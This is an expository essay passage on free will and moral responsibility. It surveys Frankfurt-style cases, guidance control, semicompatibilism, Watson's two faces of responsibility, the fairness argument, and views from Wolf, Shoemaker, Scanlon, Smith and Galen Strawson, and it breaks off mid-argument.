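Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, tested whether we excuse people who act under an irresistible threat because they could not have done otherwise. He imagined that Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts only out of fear, we excuse him. But suppose Jones acts on his original reasons and the threat plays no part, although he would have given in to it, as any reasonable man would. Frankfurt thought that Jones is then as responsible as he would have been without the threat.

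Frankfurt altered the case because someone might object that this Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and steps in only if he can see that Jones is going to decide against the act. He would then make Jones decide as he wishes by whatever means it takes, such as a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. But Jones decides on the act for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

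Fischer gave the most familiar version in 1982. Black, a neurosurgeon, implants a device in Jones's brain while removing a tumour. If Jones shows an inclination to vote for the Democrat, a computer will use the device to make him decide to vote for the Republican. Jones knows nothing about it. He votes for the Republican on his own, and the device only monitors him.

Jones could not have voted for the Democrat, or even decided to, but it would be odd to excuse him for that reason. He would have made the same decision for the same reasons without Black and his device. Frankfurt concluded that the principle of alternate possibilities is false. He thought it seems true because the circumstances that make an act unavoidable usually also bring it about, as they do with the panicking man. We accept "I couldn't help it" as an excuse because we assume it explains why the person acted, but Jones's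 inability to do otherwise doesn't explain his decision.

Frankfurt considered replacing the principle with the claim that a person is not responsible if he acted *because* he could not have done otherwise. Determinism might still excuse everyone under that version, but this was not why Frankfurt rejected it. He thought that when we accept the excuse "I had to do it", we take the person to be telling us that he did it only because he had to, and not because he really wanted to. He therefore proposed that a person is not responsible if he acted *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Adding "only" makes the new principle safe for compatibilists, but Frankfurt supported it with little more than this remark about excuses. The case of Jones, which counts against the old principle, does little to support the new one.

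### Attempts to save the principle

Defenders of the principle have looked for some alternative that Jones still has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), one approach is to appeal to his general abilities. A healthy driver stranded in the wilderness without a car still has the general ability to drive. Similarly, Jones can still vote for the Democrat in the sense that he has the necessary skills and capacities. If responsibility requires only general abilities, Jones is not a counterexample to the principle, and determinism is less of a threat, because people keep their general abilities while they are not using them. But it is doubtful that this is the kind of ability people had been worried about, since the stranded driver has it and would still have an excellent excuse for not driving home.

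Another approach is to find alternatives so slight that the device leaves them in place. Jones could not have avoided voting for the Republican, but he could have avoided doing it *on his own*, since he might have begun to lean the other way and set off the device. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too feeble to matter, because if the device had been set off, Black would have controlled Jones, and Jones would have done nothing himself. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006), Fischer imagines an agent who has no alternatives at all and, for that reason, is not responsible. If the agent might instead have blushed involuntarily and triggered an intervention, it is hard to see how that possibility alone could make him responsible.

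R. Jay Wallace, who developed P. F. Strawson's ideas into a theory of when blame is fair, thought it "suspiciously ad hoc" to insist that only robust alternatives count. Fischer answered partly by saying that not everything important in philosophy can be argued for. Other critics suggest that a flicker might matter because it indicates that nothing determined what Jones did. That seems a better defence, though it relies mostly on the absence of determination and very little on the ability to act otherwise.

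Van Inwagen moved the question from acts to facts, holding that a person is responsible for a fact only if she could at some time have prevented it. Fischer (1998), in *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will*, replied with two assassins, Sam and Jack, who know nothing of each other. They shoot the mayor at the same moment, and each bullet is enough to kill him. Neither man could have stopped the other, so neither could have prevented the mayor's death. On van Inwagen's principle, then, nobody is responsible for the fact that the mayor is dead, even though both men murdered him. Van Inwagen could say that each is responsible for his own shot and for the particular way the mayor died. Fischer objects, with some justification, that this is far too little.

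The most influential objection concerns how Black knows when to step in. He cannot wait until Jones has decided, because Jones would then have made the wrong decision on his own. He needs some earlier sign. Frankfurt had thought of this and suggested, in a footnote, that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to decide one way and never when he is about to decide the other. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet argued that any such sign leads to a dilemma:

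- If the sign, or something that goes with it, determines what Jones will decide, then a prior cause has settled his decision. Libertarians, the people the case was supposed to persuade, will no longer agree that he is responsible.
- If the sign leaves his decision open, then Jones could still have decided to vote for the Democrat after it appeared, and that is a perfectly robust alternative.

Fischer has replied to the first half. He grants that it is unclear whether Jones is responsible, but argues that if Jones isn't, this cannot be because of Black, since a device that does nothing cannot affect anyone's responsibility. So Jones's lack of alternatives does not by itself excuse him, which is the conclusion Frankfurt needed.

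Others have redesigned the case to avoid the second half, and the encyclopedia entry describes three attempts. In Pereboom's, Joe is thinking of claiming a tax deduction he knows is illegal. He could change his mind only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and nothing determines whether one will. A device in his brain will make him choose to cheat if such a reason occurs. None does, and Joe cheats. The device is triggered by something Joe would need *before* he could decide otherwise, so he never has a moment when he can decide to be honest. Yet nothing determined that he would cheat, because the reason could have occurred to him at any time.

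David Hunt's version has no sign. Jones's deliberation takes its own undetermined course, but every neural pathway that could have led to a different decision happens to be blocked. In Alfred Mele and David Robb's version, Black starts a separate process in Jones's brain. The process will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes it himself at that moment, which he does.

Critics have attacked all of these cases, and philosophers have reached no consensus about them. If structures in Jones's brain block every decision but one, they seem very close to determining that decision. But this dilemma troubles only people who already think that no one is responsible for a determined decision. For everyone else, the original story still shows that a person can be responsible without being able to do otherwise. Even a libertarian has to explain why an inability that had no influence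 on Jones's vote should affect how we judge him.

### Guidance control

If alternatives do not explain Jones's responsibility, something in the way he actually came to vote must explain it. Fischer and Ravizza tried to identify it in their 1998 book, *Responsibility and Control*. They distinguished two kinds of control with the example of a driving school car that has dual controls. Sally steers the car to the right. Her instructor is happy with this, but would have made the car go right if she had tried anything else. Sally has no *regulative control* over where the car goes, because she cannot make it go anywhere else. She does have *guidance control*, because she steers it to the right herself.

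An agent has guidance control of an act if the act comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. By a "mechanism" Fischer and Ravizza mean the process that actually leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation. Cyr sets out what the other terms require:

- **Receptivity to reasons.** In a range of possible situations with the same laws of nature, the mechanism would recognize reasons for and against acting, some of them moral, in a pattern that makes sense. If Mara would see a reason to leave the money when the fine is 1,000 euros but not when it is 2,000, something is wrong with her grasp of reasons.
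- **Reactivity to reasons.** In at least one such situation, the mechanism would recognize a sufficient reason to do otherwise and lead her to act on it. This is a much weaker requirement.
- **Ownership.** The agent must have taken responsibility for the mechanism. She must see that her choices affect the world, accept that others may fairly resent or thank her for how she exercises her agency, and base this view of herself on evidence. People usually come to do so as they grow up.

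Jones voted as a result of ordinary deliberation. To find out whether that mechanism responds to reasons, Fischer and Ravizza hold it fixed and ask how he would have voted if his reasons had been different and the device had stayed idle. If the Republican had proposed something Jones hated, his deliberation would have led him to vote for the Democrat. The mechanism therefore responds to reasons, although Jones could not have voted for the Democrat with the device in his head. The claim about how he would have voted only describes what his deliberation is like, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. If the device had fired, the vote would have come from electronic stimulation, which does not respond to reasons and is not Jones's own, since he never took responsibility for it.

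All of this is possible in a deterministic world. Determinism implies that, given her actual past, Mara takes the money, but it doesn't imply anything about what her deliberation would have produced if her reasons had been different.

To test whether the conditions are demanding enough, Mele described Fred, whose fear of leaving home is so severe that he has not gone out for ten years and missed his daughter's wedding. Fred would leave if the house were on fire, and since at least one reason would move him, he seems to meet the reactivity condition. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying at home and differs from someone with a truly irresistible urge. They hold that being able to react to one reason is being able to react to others. But they would not call him blameworthy, because for them responsibility only makes a person a candidate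 for resentment, and others may still have good reason not to resent him. This position is consistent, but it means that guidance control is less than the control a person needs before others may fairly blame her. Someone who wants free will to be the control that accountability requires may therefore have to require more than guidance control.

Ownership leads to a stranger result. Mele also described Phil, a reflective man who becomes a hard determinist and no longer believes that anyone, himself included, is a fair target of resentment. Fischer and Ravizza concluded that Phil is not a fair target. They compare him to an addict who knows that resistance is futile and so is passive towards his own behaviour. But Phil still deliberates, cares about other people and acts on what he cares about. If philosophy books had convinced Mara of the same view, it is hard to believe that the shop's owner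 would have to stop resenting her.

### Semicompatibilism

Fischer's semicompatibilism relies on guidance control, a kind of control that people could have in a deterministic world even if they were never able to do otherwise. A semicompatibilist therefore does not have to decide whether the consequence argument works, though Fischer thinks it is very strong. He sees it as an advantage of his view that our standing as persons, who may thank and resent each other, does not depend on what physicists discover about determinism.

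Frankfurt's cases alone do not establish the view. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer had himself argued that an incompatibilist can accept what Frankfurt says about Jones. The device that removes Jones's alternatives plays no part in causing what he does, while in a deterministic world the causes that remove Mara's alternatives also produce the theft.

Van Inwagen also has an argument that does not mention alternatives. Mara is not responsible for the distant past or the laws of nature. A person who is not responsible for something is not responsible for its inevitable consequences either. If determinism is true, the theft is an inevitable consequence of the past and the laws, so Mara is not responsible for it. The weak point is the rule about inevitable consequences, which Fischer's assassin case challenges. Sam is not responsible for Jack's shot, and the mayor's death is an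 inevitable consequence of that shot, but Sam is surely responsible for the death. An incompatibilist can avoid this counterexample by restricting the rule to outcomes with only one line of causes, as Mara's theft would have in a deterministic world. Whether to accept the narrower rule depends largely on whether guidance control already seems enough for responsibility.

John Maier has raised a different kind of doubt, about whether semicompatibilism is coherent. *The Agentive Modalities* (2013) explains what people can do in terms of their *options*, the things now in their power that they might choose. A person has a general ability if she has the relevant option in a suitable proportion of similar circumstances. Rachel, who speaks Mandarin, loses the option of speaking it while her mouth is numb from a dentist's injection, but she keeps the general ability. Semicompatibilists, as Maier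 understands them, accept that determinism might take away people's options but hold that it would leave them more general powers that make blame fair. Maier argues that this "may not be" a stable position if the general powers consist of options, because the powers would then disappear along with the options. *Options and Agency* (Maier 2022) extends the approach to free will itself.

Cyr replies that semicompatibilists claim only that determinism might take away options to do otherwise, not that it might take away all options. When Mara takes the money by exercising guidance control, taking it is in her power, so it is an option for her even if she has no other. Cyr then substitutes this notion of an option into Maier's definitions of ability and skill and finds that they still form a unified account. Insisting that nobody has an option unless she has at least two assumes what the semicompatibilist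 denies.

This answers the charge as Maier makes it, but it makes the account of ability somewhat less plausible. If determinism rules out every option except the one a person takes, Rachel has the option of speaking Mandarin only in circumstances in which she speaks it. If she rarely wants to, Maier's definition seems to imply that she lacks the general ability, however fluent she is. Cyr could count only the circumstances in which she tries to speak it, though trying isn't part of Maier's definition. But a semicompatibilist doesn't have to accept Maier's definitions. Fischer and Ravizza define guidance control by what a mechanism would do if the reasons were different, which doesn't depend on how many options anyone has. There may be better objections to semicompatibilism, but it doesn't seem unstable.

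### Two ways to describe Jones

Many philosophers have held that a person is responsible for an act only if she did it freely. The encyclopedia entry notes that if acting freely requires alternatives, and Frankfurt is right that responsibility does not, then responsibility does not require acting freely. Someone who accepts Frankfurt's conclusion can still define free will as the ability to act otherwise and say that responsibility does not require it, or she can hold that responsibility requires free will and deny that free will is the ability to act otherwise.

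In a 1971 essay, Frankfurt proposed that a person's will is free when she is able to have whichever will she wants, and he denied that responsibility requires a free will in this sense. His example was an addict who is glad to be addicted. The addict would take the drug whether or not he wanted to want it, so his will is not free, but he may still be responsible for taking it.

Fischer's 2006 overview contains both descriptions. He says that responsibility does not presuppose free will "in the sense of genuine access to metaphysically available alternative possibilities", which keeps the ability definition. A few pages later he writes that we prefer being creatures who sometimes act freely to being robots, or animals "who lack free will", and argues that the value of acting freely does not depend on having alternatives. On this second description, Jones has free will. Cyr uses only the second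 description, and writes of "free will, or the freedom relevant to moral responsibility". Treating the two as the same in effect adopts the responsibility definition.

Others avoided the choice by keeping the principle of alternate possibilities. Van Inwagen did so as an incompatibilist, and P. F. Strawson, in his later work, as a compatibilist. Sekatskaya and Schurz write that a compatibilist who gives up the ability to choose otherwise comes "suspiciously close to denying free will outright". That is a natural worry for someone who defines free will as the ability to do otherwise. It has no force if free will is defined as the control that responsibility requires, because Frankfurt would then have shown that free will does not require that ability.

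Semicompatibilists can agree about everything that happened to Jones and still disagree about whether he had free will when he voted. They can agree that the device left him no other vote, that he voted for his own reasons, and that people who dislike the result may hold it against him. Van Inwagen would say they disagree only because one side has changed the definition of free will.

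## 1987 to 2015: accountability told apart from other kinds of responsibility

Both sides of the argument about Jones assumed that there is only one kind of responsibility. If there are several, each may require a different kind of control, and anyone who defines free will as the control that responsibility requires has to say which kind of responsibility she means. Two examples, a real murderer and a fictional tyrant, did the most to draw attention to this possibility. The two men's acts clearly showed what they were like, but many people hesitate to blame them after learning how they grew up.

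### Robert Harris

P. F. Strawson counted a terrible upbringing among the things that exempt a person from resentment, but did not explain why. Gary Watson, a philosopher sympathetic to Strawson, tried to explain this in his 1987 essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*.

He began with easier exemptions. Resentment expresses a demand for reasonable regard, and a demand makes sense only if the person it addresses can understand it. The four-year-old who empties the till has little idea of what he owes other people, so resentment toward him is misplaced, even if a show of anger would teach him a useful lesson. A woman who is rude because she has just lost her job understands the demand, but her rudeness doesn't reflect her moral outlook, and she would condemn it herself.

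Harris's case was harder to classify. In July 1978, when he was 25, he and his younger brother took a car in California to use in a bank robbery. Two sixteen-year-old boys were eating lunch in it. Harris promised the boys that they would not be hurt, then shot them both dead as they walked away. Fifteen minutes later he ate the rest of their hamburgers and laughed at his brother for feeling sick. Other prisoners on death row hated him so much that they planned a party for the day of his execution.

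Nobody could have had a moral conversation with Harris. If resentment made sense only towards people who might listen to reason, he would be exempt from it, and a person could escape blame by being evil enough. Watson rejected this result because Harris understood what other people demanded of him and refused to do it, which makes people resent him more.

Watson then described Harris's childhood. Harris's mother gave birth to him more than two months early, after his father had beaten her. She came to hate the boy and hit him or pushed him away when he tried to touch her. One of his sisters remembered him as the most sensitive of the nine children and said he cried and cried when Bambi's mother died. At fourteen he went to a federal youth prison for stealing a car, and according to his sister, other inmates raped him several times. Later he tortured animals for fun.

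This story does not make Harris any less cruel, but it does unsettle people's resentment of him. Incompatibilists can explain this by saying that his history made him what he was, so he was not responsible. Watson gave two reasons to doubt that explanation. First, if people who hear the story had discovered that Harris was not responsible, they should stop resenting him, but they become ambivalent instead. Second, the story naturally makes his crimes seem unsurprising, but it does not show that they were inevitable. Most of his brothers and sisters had managed roughly normal lives after growing up in the same house.

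Watson thought the ambivalence came from seeing one man as both a victim and a victimizer. Sympathy for the boy and antipathy towards the man are both appropriate, but they don't combine into a single response. The story also leads us to think that we might have become just as vile after such a childhood, which makes us feel less entitled to blame him.

These are good reasons to doubt that everyone who wavers about Harris is implicitly an incompatibilist. They don't refute incompatibilism, since people may waver because they have only partly grasped what his history implies. Explaining why people have mixed feelings about Harris also doesn't establish whether it is fair to blame him.

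### JoJo and the real self

Susan Wolf, another American philosopher, invented a simpler case in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987). JoJo is the son of a sadistic dictator, who raised him to be like himself. As an adult, JoJo imprisons and tortures his subjects. He acts on exactly the desires he wants to act on, and he is happy to be the man he is.

Wolf used the case of JoJo to argue against what she called the real self view, which she found in Frankfurt and in Watson's early work. On this view, a person is responsible for an act if she can govern her conduct by her will and her will by her values. The view explains why people who act under hypnosis or from a compulsion are not responsible, since their acts don't express their values. But JoJo's acts fully express his values, and Wolf thought it might still be unfair to hold him responsible.

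Wolf thinks his upbringing matters only because it left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. She called the missing ability sanity, and offered it as a replacement for the requirement that a responsible person must have created her own self. Galen Strawson's argument that nobody can be truly responsible for anything relies on that requirement, which nobody could meet. Most people are sane, and they can be sane without having created themselves.

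In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Wolf argued that expressing oneself is not enough for blame. Earthquakes and defective tyres also have bad qualities, and they are responsible in a superficial sense for the damage they do. When we morally blame someone, we judge the person herself "in some more focused, noninstrumental, and seemingly more serious way". A person is open to such blame only if she can form her values "on the basis of what is True and Good".

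Wolf holds that wrongdoers are to blame only if they could have done better, but that people can deserve praise even if they could not have done worse. A woman who is too honest to steal can take credit for her honesty, although she could not have acted otherwise, because she is able to act on what is true and good. JoJo lacks that ability, so he is not to blame.

Wolf relied on what people think about JoJo before they have a theory. David Faraci and David Shoemaker, in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010), presented survey data that did not support her, and concluded that the real self view survives her objection. The data are a problem for an argument that appeals to common intuitions. They matter less to the suspicion that blaming JoJo would be unfair, because most people could be wrong about that.

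### Watson's two faces of responsibility

Watson replied to Wolf in *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), conceding part of her objection. He started from van Inwagen's story about a colleague who claimed not to believe in moral responsibility. When someone stole the man's books, he said, "That was a shoddy thing to do." Van Inwagen thought nobody could consistently call an act shoddy and deny that the person who did it was responsible.

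Watson answered that the colleague might have been affirming one kind of responsibility and denying another. To call the theft shoddy is to say that the thief exercised his judgement poorly and cares little about acting well. Such an appraisal, which Watson called "aretaic" from the Greek word for excellence, attributes the act to the thief. It does not imply that anyone may reprimand him or demand anything of him. Doing that would hold him accountable, which the colleague could consistently refuse to do.

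Watson insisted, against Wolf, that attributability is not superficial. Unlike an earthquake, the thief has ends of his own, and an appraisal of him concerns what he has chosen to care about. But Watson agreed that such appraisals alone don't entitle anyone to resent or sanction the thief.

He also described a person who betrays her own ideals by giving up an enriching but risky career for a dull and secure one. Her choice may be cowardly, and it shows something about her, but nobody is entitled to resent her for it unless she owes it to other people to live the best life she can. Mara, by contrast, took money from someone who could demand that she leave it alone. Watson later wrote, in a remark quoted in *Holding others responsible*, that a person is responsible "to others for something", but the woman who gave up her career is responsible for her choice without being responsible to anyone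 for it.

This example separates the two kinds of responsibility but doesn't show that they require different kinds of control. She may have had just as much control over her choice of career as Mara had over the theft. Watson needed a further argument to show a difference in control.

### The fairness argument

The argument is about what accountability does to people. It can be set out in five steps:

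1. Holding a person accountable means making demands of her and exposing her to sanctions, which are often unwelcome.
2. It is unfair to impose sanctions on a person unless she had a reasonable opportunity to avoid them.
3. So it is fair to hold a person accountable for an act only if she had a reasonable opportunity to avoid the sanctions for it.
4. Judging what an act shows about a person does not impose a sanction on her.
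5. So accountability requires a kind of control that attributability does not.

If this is right, the torture JoJo commits is attributable to him because it shows that he is cruel. Whether he is accountable for it depends on whether he ever had a reasonable opportunity to become, or act like, a better person. The same goes for Harris. Watson suggested that we should moderate our blame of anyone whose "squalid circumstances" made it overwhelmingly difficult to learn respect for the standards we apply to him.

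Hieronymi (2019) explains how the argument can lead to a conflict between responsibility and determination by the past. People's thoughts and conduct are products of their history and environment. If this rules out an adequate opportunity to avoid sanctions, then it is never fair to hold anyone accountable. Hieronymi points out that this would be a problem within ethics, because someone could accept that people in such a world really do act and decide, and still worry that sanctioning them is unfair.

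### Does a reasonable opportunity require the ability to do otherwise?

The second step of the fairness argument is about avoiding sanctions, and a person can sometimes avoid those even when she can't avoid the act. The usual way to avoid the sanctions for theft is not to steal. But suppose that Black has put a device in Mara's head that will make her take the money if she begins to decide against it, and she takes the money without any help from the device. She could not have avoided taking it, but she could have avoided the blame, because if she had begun to decide against it, the device would have taken over and nobody could fairly have resented her for what followed. So the fairness argument doesn't commit anyone to the principle that Frankfurt attacked, which says that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing.

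The argument is still a problem for compatibilists. If the past and the laws of nature ensure that Mara takes the money without help, they also ensure that she does not begin to decide against it. If determinism takes away her ability to do otherwise, it seems to take away this way of avoiding blame too.

Compatibilists therefore need an account of opportunity on which a person can have an opportunity even when it is certain that she will not take it. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, take theirs partly from criminal law. On their account, a person has a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing only if she can recognize reasons and act on them, and her situation leaves her room to do so. Someone with a serious mental illness may lack these abilities, while someone acting under a threat may have them but lack the room to use them. They observe that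 courts and ordinary people excuse wrongdoers when either condition is unmet, without asking whether determinism is true. They present the account as compatibilist but do not try to prove compatibilism in the essay.

The philosopher Michael Smith, in *Gary Watson*, explains what it could mean to have an ability and fail to use it. Suppose two people each do something harmful that they know they should not do. One has self-control that she fails to use, while the other has none. In a 1977 paper, Watson had doubted that two such people really differ, because every explanation he could find for the first person's failure implied that she had changed her mind or was unable to resist. Smith thinks that sometimes we can say only that she failed. On his view, the two people differ in what they would have done in slightly different circumstances. If Mara has self-control, there are situations very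 like the actual one in which she uses it, perhaps by thinking about the owner or by looking away from the till. For someone without self-control, the situations in which she succeeds are much less like the actual one. All this can be true even if determinism is true.

An incompatibilist may answer that Mara needed an opportunity in the exact circumstances of that evening, and that what she would have done in slightly different ones does not give her that opportunity. Similarly, a key that would open a door if its teeth were half a millimetre longer does not let its owner in. Smith could reply that such a key has no power to open the door, whereas Mara has self-control and fails to use it. They would then disagree about whether an unused power amounts to an opportunity.

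Ordinary judgements of fairness give the compatibilist some support. When people ask whether someone had a reasonable chance to avoid a penalty, they ask whether she knew the rule, whether anyone put pressure on her and whether she was competent. These things come in degrees, as they must to account for Watson's remark about squalid circumstances. If determinism removed the chance to avoid a penalty, it would remove it equally for Harris and for a wrongdoer with a happy childhood. But people may leave determinism out because they assume that the act was not determined, so this doesn't settle the matter.

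### Wallace's two conditions

Wallace had already based a theory of responsibility on fairness in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). He held that a person is responsible for an act if and only if it is fair to hold her responsible for it. Holding her responsible means being subject to attitudes such as resentment towards her and expressing them in sanctions. He thought fairness imposes two conditions, and that people could satisfy both in a deterministic world.

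Wallace's accountability condition concerns what sort of person Mara is. She must be able to grasp and apply moral reasons and to control her behaviour in the light of them, which Wallace calls the powers of reflective self-control. The four-year-old lacks these powers, so he is exempt. To meet the blameworthiness condition, Mara must also have done something wrong, by intentionally violating a moral obligation that those who blame her accept. If she takes the money believing it to be her wages, she has the powers but does not intentionally violate an obligation, so she has an excuse.

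Wallace used these conditions to answer a common argument for incompatibilism. The argument holds that excuses and exemptions all work by showing that a person could not have acted otherwise, and that if determinism is true, nobody could ever have acted otherwise, so everyone has an excuse. Wallace replied that excuses work by showing that nobody intentionally violated an obligation, and exemptions by showing that the person lacks the powers of reflective self-control. Determinism does not imply that either is true of everyone.

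He also held that a person needs only general powers, and need not be able to use them at the moment she acts. Otherwise Mara would be accountable only if she was able, at that moment, to respond to the reasons for leaving the money, and so only if she was able to leave it. Accountability would then again require the ability to act otherwise.

This is hard to accept in every case. Suppose Mara's brother drugs her tea, which gives her an irresistible craving for money for an hour. She still has her general powers of self-control, as a sleeping pianist can still play the piano, but it would be unfair to blame her for what she does in that hour. Wallace could say that she loses the powers until the drug wears off. But then the powers that matter are those she can use at the time, and an incompatibilist will ask whether she can ever use them in a way that the past and the laws of nature rule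 out.

Rossi and Warfield, in *The Relationship between Moral Responsibility and Freedom*, raise a more general objection. Even if Wallace has explained every excuse and exemption, he has shown only that his conditions are necessary for responsibility, not sufficient. A libertarian could accept both conditions and add a third, that the person was able to act otherwise given the same past and the same laws. Wallace would answer that our excuses and exemptions give us no reason to add it, and that we have no other relevant intuitions to appeal to. He regards this as a serious obstacle for the libertarian, but it may not be decisive, because van Inwagen's rule that nobody is responsible for the inevitable consequences of what she is not responsible for has some appeal that does not come from thinking about excuses.

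Wallace concluded that responsibility does not require free will, by which he meant "strong freedom", the ability to act otherwise with the past and the laws of nature held fixed. If free will instead means the control that moral accountability requires, his theory would count as an account of free will, centred on the powers of reflective self-control.

### Shoemaker and the psychopath

David Shoemaker divided responsibility into three kinds in a 2011 article and a 2015 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that judgements of attributability respond to a person's character, judgements of answerability to her evaluations of reasons, and judgements of accountability to her regard for other people.

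The psychopath is the main test case for accountability. A psychopath who cheats an old man out of his savings shows that he is callous, so the act is attributable to him. He can explain why he did it and why he thought it a better plan than robbing a bank, so he seems to be answerable for it too. Shoemaker argues that he is not accountable, because resentment conveys a demand that others be sensitive to one's interests, and that demand "is simply lost on the psychopath". He may hear the demand and even repeat it, but he cannot see why another person's interests should matter to him.

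Shoemaker also calls it pointless to address the psychopath in this way. His idea is closer to what Watson had said about children than to Schlick's theory, in which blame is appropriate when it does some good. The demand fails as a demand, whatever its effects. The psychopath therefore differs from Harris as Watson described him, who understood the demand and could flout it by rejecting it. A person who cannot understand a demand can fail to meet it but cannot flout it.

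Some philosophers think this lets the psychopath off too easily. He knows that the old man will suffer and doesn't count it as a reason to stop. The victim may think that this is as clear a case of disregard as there could be, and that his resentment is justified even if the psychopath can't understand it. Watson later accepted that a person with a severe moral impairment can do wrong in a way that is relevant to blame, but he still denied that such a person is accountable.

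Attributability may also occur without answerability. Suppose that Mara's mother goes on loving Mara's brother after concluding that he has no redeeming qualities. Her love shows a great deal about what she is like, but she could give no reasons for it. If she really has no reasons, her love is attributable to her even though she is not answerable for it. One could instead say that her love does reflect a judgement, perhaps that his being her son is reason enough.

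### Scanlon and Smith: one kind of responsibility

The American philosophers T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith reject Watson's division and what Shoemaker built on it. Smith argues in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment* (2006) that a person is responsible for something if it reflects their judgement in a way that makes it appropriate, in principle, to ask them to justify it, and that moral blame requires nothing more.

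Smith recalls failing a hearing test at school. She had fallen below a standard, but it would have made no sense to ask her to defend herself. Calling someone selfish is different, because it challenges them to justify how they weigh other people's interests or admit fault. Smith, following Scanlon, thinks this demand for justification distinguishes moral criticism from an unwelcome description.

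It follows that people are responsible for much that they never chose. Nobody decides to forget an anniversary or to be amused by a cruel joke. But what a person notices, remembers and laughs at usually depends on what she thinks important, and others may ask her to answer for that, as when they say "How could you have forgotten our anniversary?" or "What in the world do you find funny about that?" Neil Levy objected that someone who forgets a friend's birthday is responsible only if she could reasonably have done something to make remembering it more likely. Smith replied that friends expect her to remember, not merely to take steps towards remembering. Besides, she might forget to take those steps, and then Levy would have to look for something earlier she should have done.

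Smith presents Watson with a dilemma about the word "shoddy". If it only grades the theft as inferior, as an inspector might grade a piece of furniture, then Wolf was right to call such judgements superficial. If it condemns the thief, it implies that he has something to answer for. Smith sees no third reading on which the word could express Watson's aretaic blame.

She thinks Watson failed to separate whether a person is culpable from what others may do about it. Someone who spreads malicious rumours about a friend is open to serious criticism, though nobody is entitled to punish her formally. Whether to reproach her may depend on how well one knows her, whether the matter is one's own business and whether she is already sorry. Punishment and public censure need a stronger justification than a judgement of culpability does. On this view, the fairness argument applies only to when we may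 punish or reproach people, not to when they are responsible.

This is convincing for open sanctions, such as sacking Mara or telling the neighbours about her, but less convincing for resentment. If the shop's owner resents Mara and never shows it, he does more than judge her but does nothing to her. Smith can say that the fairness argument doesn't apply to him, since he imposes no sanction. But there may be another reason for a control condition on resentment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jada Strabbing argues that resenting someone involves the thought that she could have acted with more good will. If so, it would be a mistake to resent, even silently, a person who could not have done so. But if resentment involves only the thought that someone showed ill will, it fits JoJo and the psychopath.

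Wallace made a different objection to Scanlon. Criticizing a philosopher's views about causation by asking for his reasons, he argued, is nothing like blaming him for supporting sexist hiring. Blame carries an opprobrium that a demand for reasons does not explain. Smith answered that the difference lies in the subject matter. If the philosopher believed that women are inherently inferior, his belief would attract as much opprobrium as his support for sexist hiring, even if he had never chosen it.

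In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon treated the concern about opportunity as part of a separate question, about which burdens people may fairly leave one another to bear as a result of their choices. Whether someone had a good chance to avoid a loss matters a great deal to that question. But he denied that a bad upbringing, or an inability to see that an act is wrong, exempts a person from moral criticism.

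Combined with this view, the responsibility definition has a surprising result. If responsibility requires only that an act or attitude reflect a person's judgement, then Mara would have free will regarding her resentments, her sense of humour and the birthdays she forgets. Rossi and Warfield object that if responsibility requires no kind of freedom, the definition either fails or implies that there is no free will. This difficulty arises for Smith's theory, which says responsibility does not require voluntary control, but not for Wallace's, since the powers of reflective self-control are clearly a kind of control.

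Watson's distinction offers a way out. The Spanish philosopher Carlos Moya, in *A dialogue on Free Will*, says that he used to assume that responsibility requires free will, and that examples like Smith's made him more cautious. He suggests that responsibility for unchosen emotions and traits might be attributability, which would leave room to hold that accountability requires free will. Someone who takes this course has to show that attributability is a real form of responsibility, as Giulia Luvisotto has argued in *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, and not merely a way of grading people. She also has to defend some version of the fairness argument, or find another reason why accountability needs more control. For those who accept three kinds of responsibility, they compare as follows:

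| Kind | Response it licenses | Control it seems to need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Judging what the act or attitude shows about the person, for instance that she is cowardly or generous | Very little. It must express her values or character, which she need not have chosen | The mother who cannot justify her love for her son |
| Answerability | Asking for her reasons, and expecting her to reconsider if they are bad | It must depend on her judgement about reasons, but need not be voluntary | The psychopath who can explain why he cheated the old man |
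| Accountability | Moral demands, and resentment, blame or sanctions if she fails to meet them | The ability to understand moral reasons and act on them, and a reasonable opportunity to avoid the sanctions. Philosophers disagree about whether this includes the ability to act otherwise | Mara, who knew that she should leave the money |

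## 2001 to 2022: free will defined as the control that deserved blame requires

A definition of free will as the control that responsibility requires must specify a kind of responsibility, and after Watson's essay accountability was the obvious choice. From 2001 many philosophers narrowed the definition further, to the control a person needs to *deserve* blame, regardless of any good the blame might do. Galen Strawson had laid the groundwork in the 1980s.

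### Ultimate responsibility

Galen Strawson (1986), in *Freedom and Belief*, argued that there is a fundamental sense in which neither free will nor true moral responsibility exists. He linked the two because he defined free will in terms of responsibility. In *An Interview with Galen Strawson*, he told the philosopher Tamler Sommers that by free will he meant what people must have to be "responsible in this all-or-nothing way". He complained that other philosophers had muddled the subject by each deciding what the phrase should mean.

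Strawson used the story of heaven and hell to convey how strong this responsibility is. People can follow the idea without believing the story, and Strawson remarks that many atheists have thought themselves responsible in this way. His *The Bounds of Freedom* also explains the idea without theology. People have this responsibility if and only if punishing or rewarding them can be fair without any practical justification and without any appeal to the fair sharing of burdens. If somebody has to bear the loss of the 200 euros, it may be fairer for Mara to bear it than for the shop's owner, but making her repay the money for that reason is not punishing her.

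Strawson argued that nobody can be responsible in this way. Applied to Mara, one of the versions that Strawson gave in 1994 runs roughly as follows:

1. Mara took the money for a reason, and which reasons moved her depended on how she was, mentally speaking.
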